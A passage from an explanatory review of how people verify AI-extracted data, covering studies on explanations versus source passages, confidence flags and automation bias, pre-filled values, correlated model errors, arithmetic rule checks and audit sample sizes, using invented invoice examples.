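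The researchers suggest that people took the easy option when a full check was hard. For people shown an explanation, that meant agreeing with the answer. People shown three paragraphs that might not cover every item in a list may have preferred to reject it. This analysis was exploratory and split only 15 answers into two groups, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. But it fits the way passages work. One line is enough to support an invoice number, while a list of side effects in a trial report may need several paragraphs. A search that returns only three can make a correct list look unsupported.

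### What the experiment can't settle

The explanations may have been unusually misleading. The researchers prompted the model to justify the answer, whether or not it was right, but told participants that the text was another AI's check on whether the answer was correct. Participants therefore had reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent opinion. For some wrong answers, the model instead wrote that the answer was incorrect. The researchers kept those explanations, without which participants would probably have accepted even more errors. A stronger model asked to assess the answer impartially might do much better, but the experiment didn't test this.

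The errors were also artificial. A model wrote them to be plausible, and an invented location such as Alberta would not appear in the article. Many real extraction errors are values copied from the wrong line or patient group. Source passages could help less with these errors, because the search would find the wrong value in the text and show it to the reviewer. A 30% error rate is also far higher than in most real extraction work, and people who rarely see errors may check less carefully.

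The participants had no stake in the dataset, so professional reviewers might read explanations more critically, though expertise doesn't guarantee that they will. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers in food science, cites evidence that specialists in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) trusted wrong AI output too much when it came with helpful-looking diagrams.

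### Evidence without a verdict

A source passage and an explanation differ in length, style, and whether they give the reviewer a conclusion. Irons and colleagues think the last difference is the important one. They cite older research on automation, which found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information for them but become worse at noticing errors when it also recommends a decision.

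*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already found this pattern in an early experiment with language models, in which 80 people judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive. The task was fact-checking rather than extraction, and the model, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old. Seeing ten Wikipedia passages raised people's accuracy from 59% to 73%. Seeing an AI explanation instead raised it to 74%, and people took less than half as long as they did with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who saw it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people with passages and 49% for people with no help. People who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

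The researchers tried two remedies. First, they showed people an argument that the claim was true beside an argument that it was false. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% in cases where the single explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the explanation had been right. Second, they showed the passages and the explanation together. Accuracy when the explanation was wrong was 43%, not significantly better than with the explanation alone, and people took as long as they did with the passages alone. With only 16 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result gives little support to Irons and colleagues' suggestion that a mixture of materials might reduce over-reliance.

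In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separated the evidence from the verdict more carefully. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. People then judged sentences from Gemini's answers, and each group saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was low and only about 60% of its verdicts were right.

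Showing people only search results and selected quotations, without the fact-checker's verdict, worked best. When the verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people with no help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were more accurate when the verdict was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly less accurate than people with no help when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, so selecting the quotations was useful.

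Many extraction systems send people only the low-scoring fields. If the same model also explains those values, reviewers see its explanations where it is most likely to be wrong. A product could show the source page or passages and leave out the model's explanation, at least until the reviewer has made a decision.

In a later round, the same pool of people had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, showing the quotations alone no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and showing the full output with the verdict and confidence score reduced it. A reviewer who checks invoices every day may therefore gain little accuracy from selected evidence, though it could still save time.

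People also have to read the evidence. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people AI answers to difficult questions, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. People agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers when they had neither, 82.8% with only an explanation, 68.2% with only sources, and 76.9% with both, so adding an explanation removed most of the benefit of the sources. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't click. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people click more.

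Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant seemed not to have used the supporting material, so their results describe people who opened it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where opening sources was optional, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

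## Whether reviewers act on flags, and how they treat unflagged fields

Source passages and flags help only if reviewers open the passages and act on the flags. Flags also affect how reviewers treat unflagged fields, because a reviewer who trusts the software will skip those. Researchers who study alarms, such as those that warn pilots about failing equipment, distinguish between these two behaviours. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define *compliance* as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and *reliance* as the tendency to do nothing as long as no alert appears. In data extraction, compliance means checking a field because it is flagged, and reliance means skipping a field because it isn't.

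Flagging saves time by letting reviewers skip unflagged fields, so some reliance on it is intended. The danger is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call apparent over-reliance a recognised source of bad outcomes. It can lead a reviewer to approve a flagged value without checking it properly, or never to look at an unflagged value that is wrong.

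### Why better extraction makes each flag less useful

Suppose a company's software extracts 1,000 fields and gets 5% of them wrong. It flags 80% of the wrong values, but also 10% of the correct ones. The company then switches to a model that gets only 1% wrong and flags wrong and correct values at the same rates as before.

| | 5% of values wrong | 1% of values wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values with a flag | 40 | 8 |
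| Correct values with a flag | 95 | 99 |
| All flagged fields | 135 | 107 |
| Share of flagged fields that are wrong | 30% | 7% |
| Wrong values without a flag | 10 | 2 |
| Share of unflagged fields that are wrong | 1.2% | 0.2% |

A reviewer finds an error in about one of every three flagged fields with the old model, but only about one in 13 with the new one, because there are fewer errors to catch while about a hundred correct values are still flagged. To keep the share of flagged fields that contain errors at 30%, the developer would have to cut the proportion of correct values that are flagged from 10% to 1.9%.

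A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth checking. In the earlier example of invoice totals, checking was worthwhile whenever the chance of an error was above 2%. By that standard, the reviewer should check every flagged field in both columns and skip every unflagged one. But reviewers may feel that making 13 checks to find one error wastes their time, even when the checks are worthwhile.

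The new model still leaves fewer errors in the data. If reviewers overlook a fifth of the flagged errors, 18 wrong values remain with the old model and about 4 with the new one. Even if the false alarms made reviewers careless enough to overlook three-fifths of the flagged errors, about 7 would remain with the new model.

### False alarms are visible and missed errors are not

After checking many flagged values that turn out to be correct, reviewers may respond slowly to new flags or ignore them, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. But reviewers who skip unflagged fields never learn about the errors in them. With experience, they may therefore act on fewer flags (lower compliance) while still trusting unflagged fields (high reliance), even if the flags miss many errors.

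Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the effects of false alarms and missed failures on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge failed by leaving its permitted range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for every failure but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

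False alarms did more harm than misses. People's d′, a standard score for how well they told failures from normal readings (higher is better), was 3.03 with no alarm, 2.61 with the alarm that missed failures and 2.04 with the one that gave false alarms. Students in the false-alarm group also steered worse than those with a perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge instead of trusting the silence. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses seemed to affect only reliance.

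Students in the false-alarm group still acted on many of the alarms. They responded to 93% of the real ones and reported a failure after 35% of the false ones. But 56% of their alarms were real, compared with only 30% or 7% in the invoice example, so the cry-wolf effect could be stronger in data extraction.

Students whose alarm missed most failures noticed 95% of those missed failures themselves. This result is harder to apply to invoice review. The students knew from the start that the alarm would miss some failures, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. A reviewer who skips an unflagged invoice field gets no such signal.

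### Values that are already filled in

Most extraction screens show the reviewer a finished value, which can influence the check whether or not the value is flagged. Survey organisations had this problem long before language models, in *dependent verification*, where a second worker sees the first worker's result and checks it for errors. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) found that people who checked the coding of survey answers missed at least 50% of the errors, and that people who checked lists of homes added only 81% of the missing homes.

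In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested confidence flags on a task close to data extraction. Eighteen clinicians, most of them still in medical school, marked the symptoms, treatments and other medical concepts in patient notes and matched each to a standard term from a list of more than 400,000. In the main part of the study, software had filled in about three-quarters of the items, and 85% of its suggested terms were correct.

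One group also saw a star on high-confidence terms and a red exclamation mark on low-confidence ones. The low-confidence terms were wrong 30% of the time, so the exclamation mark was as reliable as the flags in the 5% column above. The exclamation mark made no noticeable difference to how often people corrected wrong terms, and one participant said they paid little attention to the symbols. Only five people saw them, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers suggest that a more prominent design might have worked better.

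The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong terms unchanged. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence" in the sense of mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. Most accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong terms, but one accepted 58%, even though they had been more accurate than their group's average in an earlier part of the study.

Pre-filled items also made people worse at finding omissions. Of the items the software had not pre-filled, the median participant with suggestions marked 58%, compared with 74% for those without. Only three people worked without suggestions, but comparing each person with their own earlier work showed the same pattern. People who now had suggestions found an average of 12% fewer of these harder items than before, while those without found 4% more. Participants did not notice the change, and those with suggestions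 all believed that the pre-filled items had made the rest easier to find. Similarly, a reviewer who sees twenty completed fields on an invoice might overlook one that was wrongly left blank.

People did learn where the software tended to fail. In the earlier part of the study, they chose a passage and the software offered a list of ten possible terms. They searched beyond the list only 17% of the time when it contained the right term, but more than 80% of the time for items that were usually difficult for the software. For one group, the researchers then removed the right term from some lists where the software would normally have included it. People searched beyond the list for only 73% of those items and correctly labelled 53% of them, compared with 76% in the other groups. This suggests that reviewers may miss wrong values with high confidence scores, which are likely to appear in fields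 that the software usually gets right.

A much larger experiment used a plain extraction task without flags. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten figures, supposedly extracted by an AI but in fact prepared by the researchers, who scored only the last seven. Four of those were wrong. The chance of catching an error depended heavily on its type:

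| Error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the definition in the instructions | 31% |

The definition was printed at the bottom of every screen. People were evidently much better at comparing two numbers than at deciding whether a number was the right kind. On the stationery invoice, they would probably catch the misread 330.00 more often than the 480.00 taken from the wrong line.

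Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they let more errors through than those who only had to click. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% compared with 66%). Extraction software often makes correcting a value similarly harder than accepting it, because accepting takes one click while correcting requires finding and typing the right value.

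Accepting a wrong suggestion doesn't always mean that the suggestion did harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied question answering, not extraction. For questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers with brief explanations. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. But the questions the model got wrong were hard for people too. They answered only 19.3% correctly without help and 24.6% with the suggestions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of those who adopted a wrong answer would probably have given another wrong answer on their own. An invoice reviewer can usually find the right value without help, so the same rate of accepting wrong suggestions would do far more harm.

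### An error somewhere other than the flag

When a document contains an error, a flag can also draw the reviewer to the wrong part of it. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) studied this with photographs of chocolate bars. In each of two experiments, 30 people had up to five seconds to decide whether a tray of 81 bars contained a damaged one. They first saw a simulated AI's verdict on whether the tray was faulty, which was right 70% of the time. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

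The second experiment used only small fractures, which are hard to see. The boxes cut the overall error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, and when the box was in the right place, people made errors on only 1.9% of trays, down from 32.7%. When the tray was faulty but the box surrounded an undamaged bar, errors rose from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye tracking helped to explain the increase. People looked at the box, saw nothing wrong and spent less time on the rest of the tray, an average of 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6. They looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials, down from 75%.

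Müller and colleagues nevertheless found little sign of over-reliance. People rarely reported a fault just because there was a box, and when the AI wrongly passed a faulty tray, they did not search it significantly less in the half of the experiment with boxes. This may be an easier test than data extraction, because anyone who looks at a broken bar can see that it is broken. The AI's verdict also seems to have influenced people somewhat. Without boxes, they missed 43.1% of faults when the AI had passed the tray but about 30% when it had called the tray faulty. The second experiment had no trials without AI, so it can't show whether a pass made people less careful or a warning made them more careful.

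A flag on the wrong invoice field is much like the misplaced box. If the software flags the date but the error is in the balance, a reviewer who finds the date correct may conclude that the flag was a false alarm and move on to the next invoice. The flag would then have done harm, because without it the reviewer might have looked over the whole page.

### When errors are rare

Errors were far more common in these studies than in most extraction work, as they were in the experiments on displays and explanations. In the chocolate experiments, 66% of the trays were faulty. The AI was wrong on 62% of the questions that Xu and colleagues analysed, and 57% of the scored emissions figures were wrong. About 15% of the terms the clinicians saw were wrong, which is still three times the error rate a reviewer would see with the 5% model.

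Müller and colleagues raise this problem. They suspect that some people might give up searching if faults were rare, but they cite earlier research in which people were reluctant to stop checking a machine's work even when faults were extremely rare. They add that a high fault rate can be realistic if people see only the cases the AI was uncertain about. In the invoice example, the fault rate is high only among the fields the old model flagged, 30% of which were wrong. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how people treat a short queue of doubtful values than to how they check a whole document that is nearly perfect.

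### When reviewers disagree about what is correct

So far, a value has been either right or wrong. In research articles, reviewers may not agree on which. Work, Bentley and Schlegel, in *Human Alignment on Evaluating LLMs for Literature Review Extraction*, had three people independently judge 72 values that an AI system had extracted from abstracts about the spread of disease. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

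kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The reviewers' kappa was 0.204, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They disagreed most about descriptions of the study population, where they had to decide how much detail was enough, but they also disagreed substantially about a field with only two possible categories.

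Kappa alone doesn't show how often the reviewers disagreed. If each reviewer had marked half the values correct, a kappa of 0.204 would mean that two reviewers agreed about 60% of the time. If each had marked 90% correct, it would mean about 86%, because they would agree on most values by chance. The three researchers, who work for Reliant AI, don't give the percentages in their short conference summary. Even 86% agreement would mean that one in seven values depended on which of two people checked it. One reviewer may consider a flag on such a value a false alarm while another finds it useful, and checking more carefully won't resolve the disagreement if the schema doesn't define the field clearly.

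### Reading a company's own review logs

An organisation that extracts data every day can find out how its own reviewers behave, but obvious figures, such as the share of flagged values they change, are easy to misread. If reviewers change 7% of flagged values, they may have caught every error because only 7% were wrong, or approved about three-quarters of the errors because 30% were wrong.

The time reviewers spend is not a reliable sign of care either. Beck and colleagues found that people spent about 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged the figure correctly. Extremely short times may be a better sign of carelessness, since some of the clinicians accepted suggestions in less than a second and the fastest workers tended to make more errors.

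Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, recommend recording whether a person doubted an answer, whether they checked it, and whether the check changed their decision. Their review covers chatbots and similar systems. Nearly all the studies in it measured how much the AI influenced people's decisions, and few directly measured doubt or checking. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that records of whether people opened a source or revised an answer could supply some of the missing data. For extraction, a log could show whether the reviewer opened each flagged field, looked at the source and changed the value. Interpreting the log would still require rechecking a random sample of the flagged values that reviewers left unchanged, to estimate the miss rate, and a sample of the unflagged values.

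### Remedies for inattention

**Entering a value before seeing the AI's** has the best support. Lyberg and colleagues report that *independent verification*, in which the checker can't see the first result, reduces undetected errors, though it costs more, is harder to organise and is not error-free. For the same reason, double entry left far fewer errors in the students' data sheets than a visual check did.

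Hiding the AI's value may add little time if the software hides only doubtful values. The clinicians took a median of 5 seconds to settle on a term when the suggestion was right and 7 seconds when they started from scratch, but a wrong suggestion slowed them by about 5 seconds on average. At those rates, suggestions stop saving time once about 29% of them are wrong. In the invoice example, 30% of the values flagged under the old model were wrong. The 29% figure is a rough estimate from one task, and it mixes medians with averages.

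Making people respond to every flag isn't enough to ensure that they catch the AI's errors. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues had the AI split each question into steps, and people had to answer the low-confidence steps before submitting. On questions that the AI got wrong, their final accuracy was 20.5%, almost the same as the 19.3% for people without help. The paper is inconsistent about whether people could see the AI's own answers to the steps, so this was not a clean test of having them answer before seeing the AI's answer. On some difficult science questions, the AI was confident about every step, so people didn't have to answer any of them, and the final answer was still wrong.

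Levy and colleagues propose planting some wrong suggestions and telling people when they accept one. Beck and colleagues also suggest planting errors throughout a task, but neither team tested the idea. Planting 20 wrong values among the 107 flagged fields in the 1% example would raise the share of errors in the queue from 7% to 22%, which might keep reviewers alert. It would also measure their miss rate, but only roughly, since a reviewer who missed 4 of the 20 could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because a test made of typing mistakes would be a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors of definition, which people caught less than half as often. The software would also have to remove every planted error before it reached the database.

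Levy and colleagues gave the clinicians detailed feedback during training but none afterwards, and suggest that continuing it might help. The students who watched the gauge got feedback after every trial, yet those with many false alarms still did worse than students with no alarm. Since everyone got feedback, we can't tell from the experiment how they would have done without it. In the study of newborns, errors fell with each round of checks, which is consistent with feedback helping, but there was no comparison group. Giving feedback on skipped fields also requires someone to check them.

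**Shorter sessions.** None of these experiments compared long sessions with short ones, and Beck and colleagues think their ten tables were too few to reveal effects of fatigue. There are hints that fatigue matters. Clinicians who could pick terms from a good list marked 12% more items than those who had to search for every term, which the researchers attribute to less fatigue. Müller and colleagues had to replace a participant who fell asleep while inspecting chocolate. These hints give managers enough reason to compare miss rates early and late in a shift, but they don't suggest a particular time limit.

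Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. The sum may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people notice errors in three tasks. An extraction team could tell reviewers, for instance, that the software often confuses the total with the balance due.

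**Separating judgement from correction.** Having to type a correction discouraged people from rejecting values, so Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of workers mark errors and another fix them. They did not test this. It might catch more errors, but people who only had to click to reject a value also rejected more correct figures, so the second group would spend some time on values that needed no correction.

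People with a more negative view of AI caught more of the wrong emissions figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Only a minority of participants had completed the survey of attitudes, a week earlier, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. Among the clinicians, past accuracy did not predict who would accept wrong suggestions. A company that picks reviewers for their data extraction skill may therefore not get the people best at catching a machine's mistakes.

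## How the verification workflow determines the errors that remain

Flags, source passages and careful reviewers each remove some errors, but the people who use the data need to know how many are left. A full count adds spoiled values and omissions to the unflagged and missed errors counted earlier:

errors that remain = wrong values accepted without a check + wrong values that a reviewer checked but missed + correct values that a reviewer spoiled + omissions that nobody looked for.

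In an invented example, software extracts 10,000 fields and gets 1,000 wrong. A threshold lets 7,000 fields through without a check, and 2% of them are wrong, which leaves 140 errors. The other 3,000 fields go to reviewers and contain the remaining 860 wrong values. Reviewers miss 25% of these, or 215. They also wrongly change 1% of the 2,140 correct values they review, which adds about 21 errors. About 376 errors remain, or 3.8% of the fields.

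That total excludes omissions. If the software also skipped 100 lines in invoice tables and reviewers checked only the values it returned, those 100 lines would be missing from the dataset too. Real omissions can be larger. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of difficult documents, describes an investor report with up to 52 rows of revenue per company, from which Reducto's software returned only one or two. A reviewer could confirm those rows without noticing that the rest were missing. Comparing several models can help catch omissions. *ExtractBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, sent a field to a person if most models left it blank but a minority found a value.

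Some published formulas leave out most of the remaining errors. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for collecting data on battery ageing, assumes that reviewers are always right and calculates the remaining error as selective risk times coverage. In the example, that gives 2% × 70% = 1.4%, or 140 errors instead of 376.

Reviewers can introduce errors into correct data. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026), people corrected data that two AI models had extracted from an 1887 French medical directory. One reviewer accidentally blanked every field of an entry. After that person's review, 1.8% of the characters were wrong, compared with 1.4% in the better model's output. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers change correct values separately from how often they accept wrong ones.

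In the invented example, the miss rate matters most. Halving it would remove about 108 errors. Halving the error rate among accepted fields would remove only about 53, because the 70 wrong values no longer accepted would go to reviewers, who would miss some of them. Halving the rate of spoiled values would remove 11. With a miss rate of 5%, though, reviewers would miss only 43 errors, and the 140 accepted without review would be the largest group. Halving the software's errors among both accepted and queued fields would help more than any of these changes, leaving about 203 errors.

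### Checking everything

If reviewers checked all 10,000 fields with the same miss rate, they would miss 250 errors and introduce 90 new ones, leaving 340. In the 7,000 extra fields, they would catch 105 of the 140 wrong values but introduce errors into 69 correct ones, so the total would fall by only 36. If the longer job made reviewers less attentive and their miss rate rose to 40%, 490 errors would remain, more than if they had checked only the flagged fields. The two workflows leave the same number of errors when the miss rate in the full review is about 29%.

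Lonkar gives a rule for when a check is worth its cost:

chance of an error now > chance of an error after review + (cost of a check / cost of an error).

In the earlier example, where a check costs £0.50 and an error costs £25, the break-even error rate of 2% assumed a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer misses 25% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct values, the break-even rate rises to about 4%. At those costs, the 7,000 accepted fields wouldn't be worth checking.

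### Comparing two independent extractions

In independent double extraction, the two extractors can be a person and an AI system, or two models. If both are models, people only resolve the differences between their extractions.

Suppose each extractor gets 1,000 of the 10,000 fields wrong, and the person who resolves their differences gets 10% of them wrong. If the extractors' mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 100 fields. Say they give the same wrong value on 60 of these. These 60 errors go unnoticed because the values match. At least one extractor is wrong on 1,900 fields, so their values differ on the other 1,840. Resolving these differences leaves 184 errors, which brings the total to 244 with the 60 that went unnoticed.

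Now suppose the extractors are just as accurate but tend to fail on the same fields. Both are wrong on 500, and they give the same wrong value on 400. They differ on only 1,100 fields. Resolving those leaves 110 errors, and the 400 matching errors go undetected, for a total of 510. A manager might think this pair was better, because the extractors agree on 89% of fields instead of 82% and there is less to review.

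| Workflow (invented numbers) | Human work | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything, 25% missed | 10,000 checks | 340 |
| Check everything, 40% missed | 10,000 checks | 490 |
| Check flagged fields, 25% missed | 3,000 checks | 376 |
| Person and AI, unrelated mistakes | 10,000 extractions and 1,840 differences | 244 |
| Two models, unrelated mistakes | 1,840 differences | 244 |
| Two models, many shared mistakes | 1,100 differences | 510 |

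Different assumptions would change the order. The table mainly shows how much depends on whether the extractors make the same mistakes.

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI replace the second human extractor in systematic reviews, with that person resolving differences instead. The researchers tested Elicit and GPT-4o on 90 extractions from 30 articles. Elicit made errors in 10 and GPT-4o in 14. Both failed on the same four, but they made an identical error only once. This is encouraging for pairing the two tools, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed workflow, which depends on how often an AI and a person make the same mistake. The researchers couldn't measure that because they compared the tools with data that two people had already reconciled.

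Who resolves differences between the extractors also matters. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, a review of studies that repeatedly survey young people during daily life, used Elicit as the second extractor for 63 studies. The original human extractor, who was therefore judging their own work, resolved the differences they could and took the rest to a group. When two people had extracted a study, they met to discuss their differences.

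The software also needs to compare values by meaning, or it will send people differences such as "2.0" and "2.00" to check. Oberoi (2026), in *Why AI should read every number twice*, an opinion article by a company's technology chief, advises converting numbers, dates and identifiers to a standard form before comparing them. Oberoi also warns that a second reading made with access to the first tends to agree with it.

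### When both extractors make the same mistake

Multiplying two error rates gives the chance that both extractors are wrong only if their errors are independent. Yi used this calculation to estimate that two models with error rates of 8.7% and 4.4% would share an error on fewer than 0.4% of fields, but in practice models can share errors on far more fields than this method predicts.

Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract data from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young people. Of the 384 fields, GPT-5.2 got 25 wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 21 wrong, not counting partly correct answers. Both were wrong on 15 fields, compared with about 1.4 expected if their errors had been independent. They may not have given the same wrong value each time, and mistakes in the human reference data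 could explain some of the overlap. The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but its table gives 339 of 384, or 88.3%.

Using more models doesn't remove all errors from the answers they agree on. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonar Pro and GPT-5.2 each extracted 22 items from each of 91 papers on AI for brain imaging. All four agreed on 910 of 1,994 items, but 4.7% of those shared answers had the wrong meaning. Under a stricter test that also counted differences in wording, 14.2% were wrong.

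Agreement among the models was a much better sign of accuracy on simple items than on hard ones. By the stricter test, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time on simple items, 73.2% on items of medium difficulty and 38.1% on the hardest, which required judgements about research methods. The last figure is rough because the models were unanimous on only 21 of the hardest items. In a simulation without human reviewers, accepting unanimous answers and quickly checking those on which three models agreed cut estimated human effort by about 59%, assuming that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review.

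Evidence from multiple-choice questions suggests that better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. A form allows many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so accidental matches should be rarer. But a form can contain one wrong answer that is especially easy to mistake for the right one, such as the 480.00 on the stationery invoice.

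Running the same model twice is an even weaker check. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) found that repeated runs of gpt-5.6-terra generally agreed with each other more than with other models or with the human reference. Some disagreements between models came from unclear instructions. People also disagreed about whether erratic driving meant that the police had suspected intoxication or stopped the driver for a traffic violation. A clearer definition of that field would help more than adding another extractor.

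Poor print can mislead people and models in the same way. In Yi's directory, a hyphen split the name "Taibout" across two lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B both read it as "Taitbout", and the software accepted it without a check. In a second pair of models, Llama 4 Maverick read "Taitbout" and Grok 4 read "Taihout", and the reviewer chose "Taitbout". The results from the two pairs matched, so the error also passed the final comparison.

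Even without AI, two people extracting the same data can misunderstand it in the same way. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* describes a dataset that still contained errors after two trained people had extracted the data independently and an expert had resolved their disagreements. Many of the corrections involved how a field was defined rather than careless mistakes.

### Rules that the values must obey

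A rule check can catch a mistake that two extractors share, because it compares a value with other numbers in the document. Zhou and Snyder (2026), in *TableVision*, used printed totals to check election results from old books. In one book, a typist and a machine both read a broken "42" as "12", but the column adds up to its printed total only with 42. Sums can also expose omissions. In another table, software read the digits correctly but mistook a township's row for a heading, so the columns fell short of their totals by exactly that township's votes.

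Zhou and Snyder applied the check to 2,201 columns of Wisconsin results. It accepted 2,042, and 933 of the 934 accepted sums that the researchers could test matched official returns. The check can't detect a column filed under the wrong candidate's name, because the column still adds up. It also depends on readings that are already nearly right. On three badly scanned pages, it accepted 23 columns read by much weaker programs, and all 23 were wrong.

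Rules also raise false alarms. In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) wrote arithmetic rules for two collections of receipts. Even after a person had corrected the data, 3.5% of the documents in one collection and 4.5% in the other broke a rule. The causes included confusion between decimal points and commas, discounts that the schema couldn't represent, cropped images and receipts with incorrect sums. Lonkar therefore advises treating a failed rule as a sign of inconsistency, not as proof that the extraction is wrong.

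Hemmer and colleagues' software skips a check if any number it needs is missing, so a document with an omission can pass. Missing numbers are common even in official accounts. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) found that 9.2% of 104,408 totals in company filings didn't add up because one of their parts had no number. Software could calculate the missing number from the total, but Zhou and Snyder refuse to do this because the column would then add up even if other numbers in it were wrong.

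### Auditing the accepted fields

Estimating the errors among accepted fields requires checking a random sample of them against the documents. *Comparability in the public olfactory record* (2026), a study of data on smells, notes that the extracted values can look reasonable as a whole even when they are wrong. The researchers printed each sampled value beside its source sentence and drew a new sample whenever they changed the extraction program.

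If a share p of the accepted fields is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance is 4.9%. An audit of 300 fields that finds no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, Lonkar gives this upper limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Checks, none finding an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
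|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small audits that find no errors are common and prove little. Yi checked 60 values on which two models had agreed and found no errors, but nearly 5% of such values could still have been wrong. In one check, Wang approved all 50 high-confidence values, which by Wang's own calculation is compatible with an error rate of about 7%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that a clinician approved ten out of ten extracted facts, and acknowledges that a system with 90% accuracy could easily produce that result. A small sample can still be enough to reject a bad system. The smell researchers withdrew one extraction program after a random sample of twelve results contained only four chemical compounds.

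Auditors miss errors too. If they overlook a quarter of them, finding none in 300 checks shows only that the true error rate is below about 1.3%. Like other reviewers, auditors should enter each value themselves before seeing the software's. Checking extracted values also won't reveal missing rows, so auditors need to read some whole pages and list what the software left out.

The 300 checks also have to be independent, and fields from the same document often contain errors together. Suppose software gets every field wrong on 2% of invoices because of one supplier's unusual layout. An auditor who checks one field on each of 300 random invoices has a 0.2% chance of seeing no errors. An auditor who instead makes the 300 checks on 20 fields from each of 15 random invoices has a 74% chance. Gurram's estimates of clustering on receipts and forms imply that 300 checks of this kind give about as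 much information as 120 to 160 independent ones. Finding no errors would then put the limit on the error rate at roughly 2%.

Sampling fields at random from the whole batch avoids this problem, but the result applies only to that batch. Lonkar warns that many invoices that use the same supplier's template are not independent evidence of how the software will perform on other invoices.

### Why corrections give a biased picture

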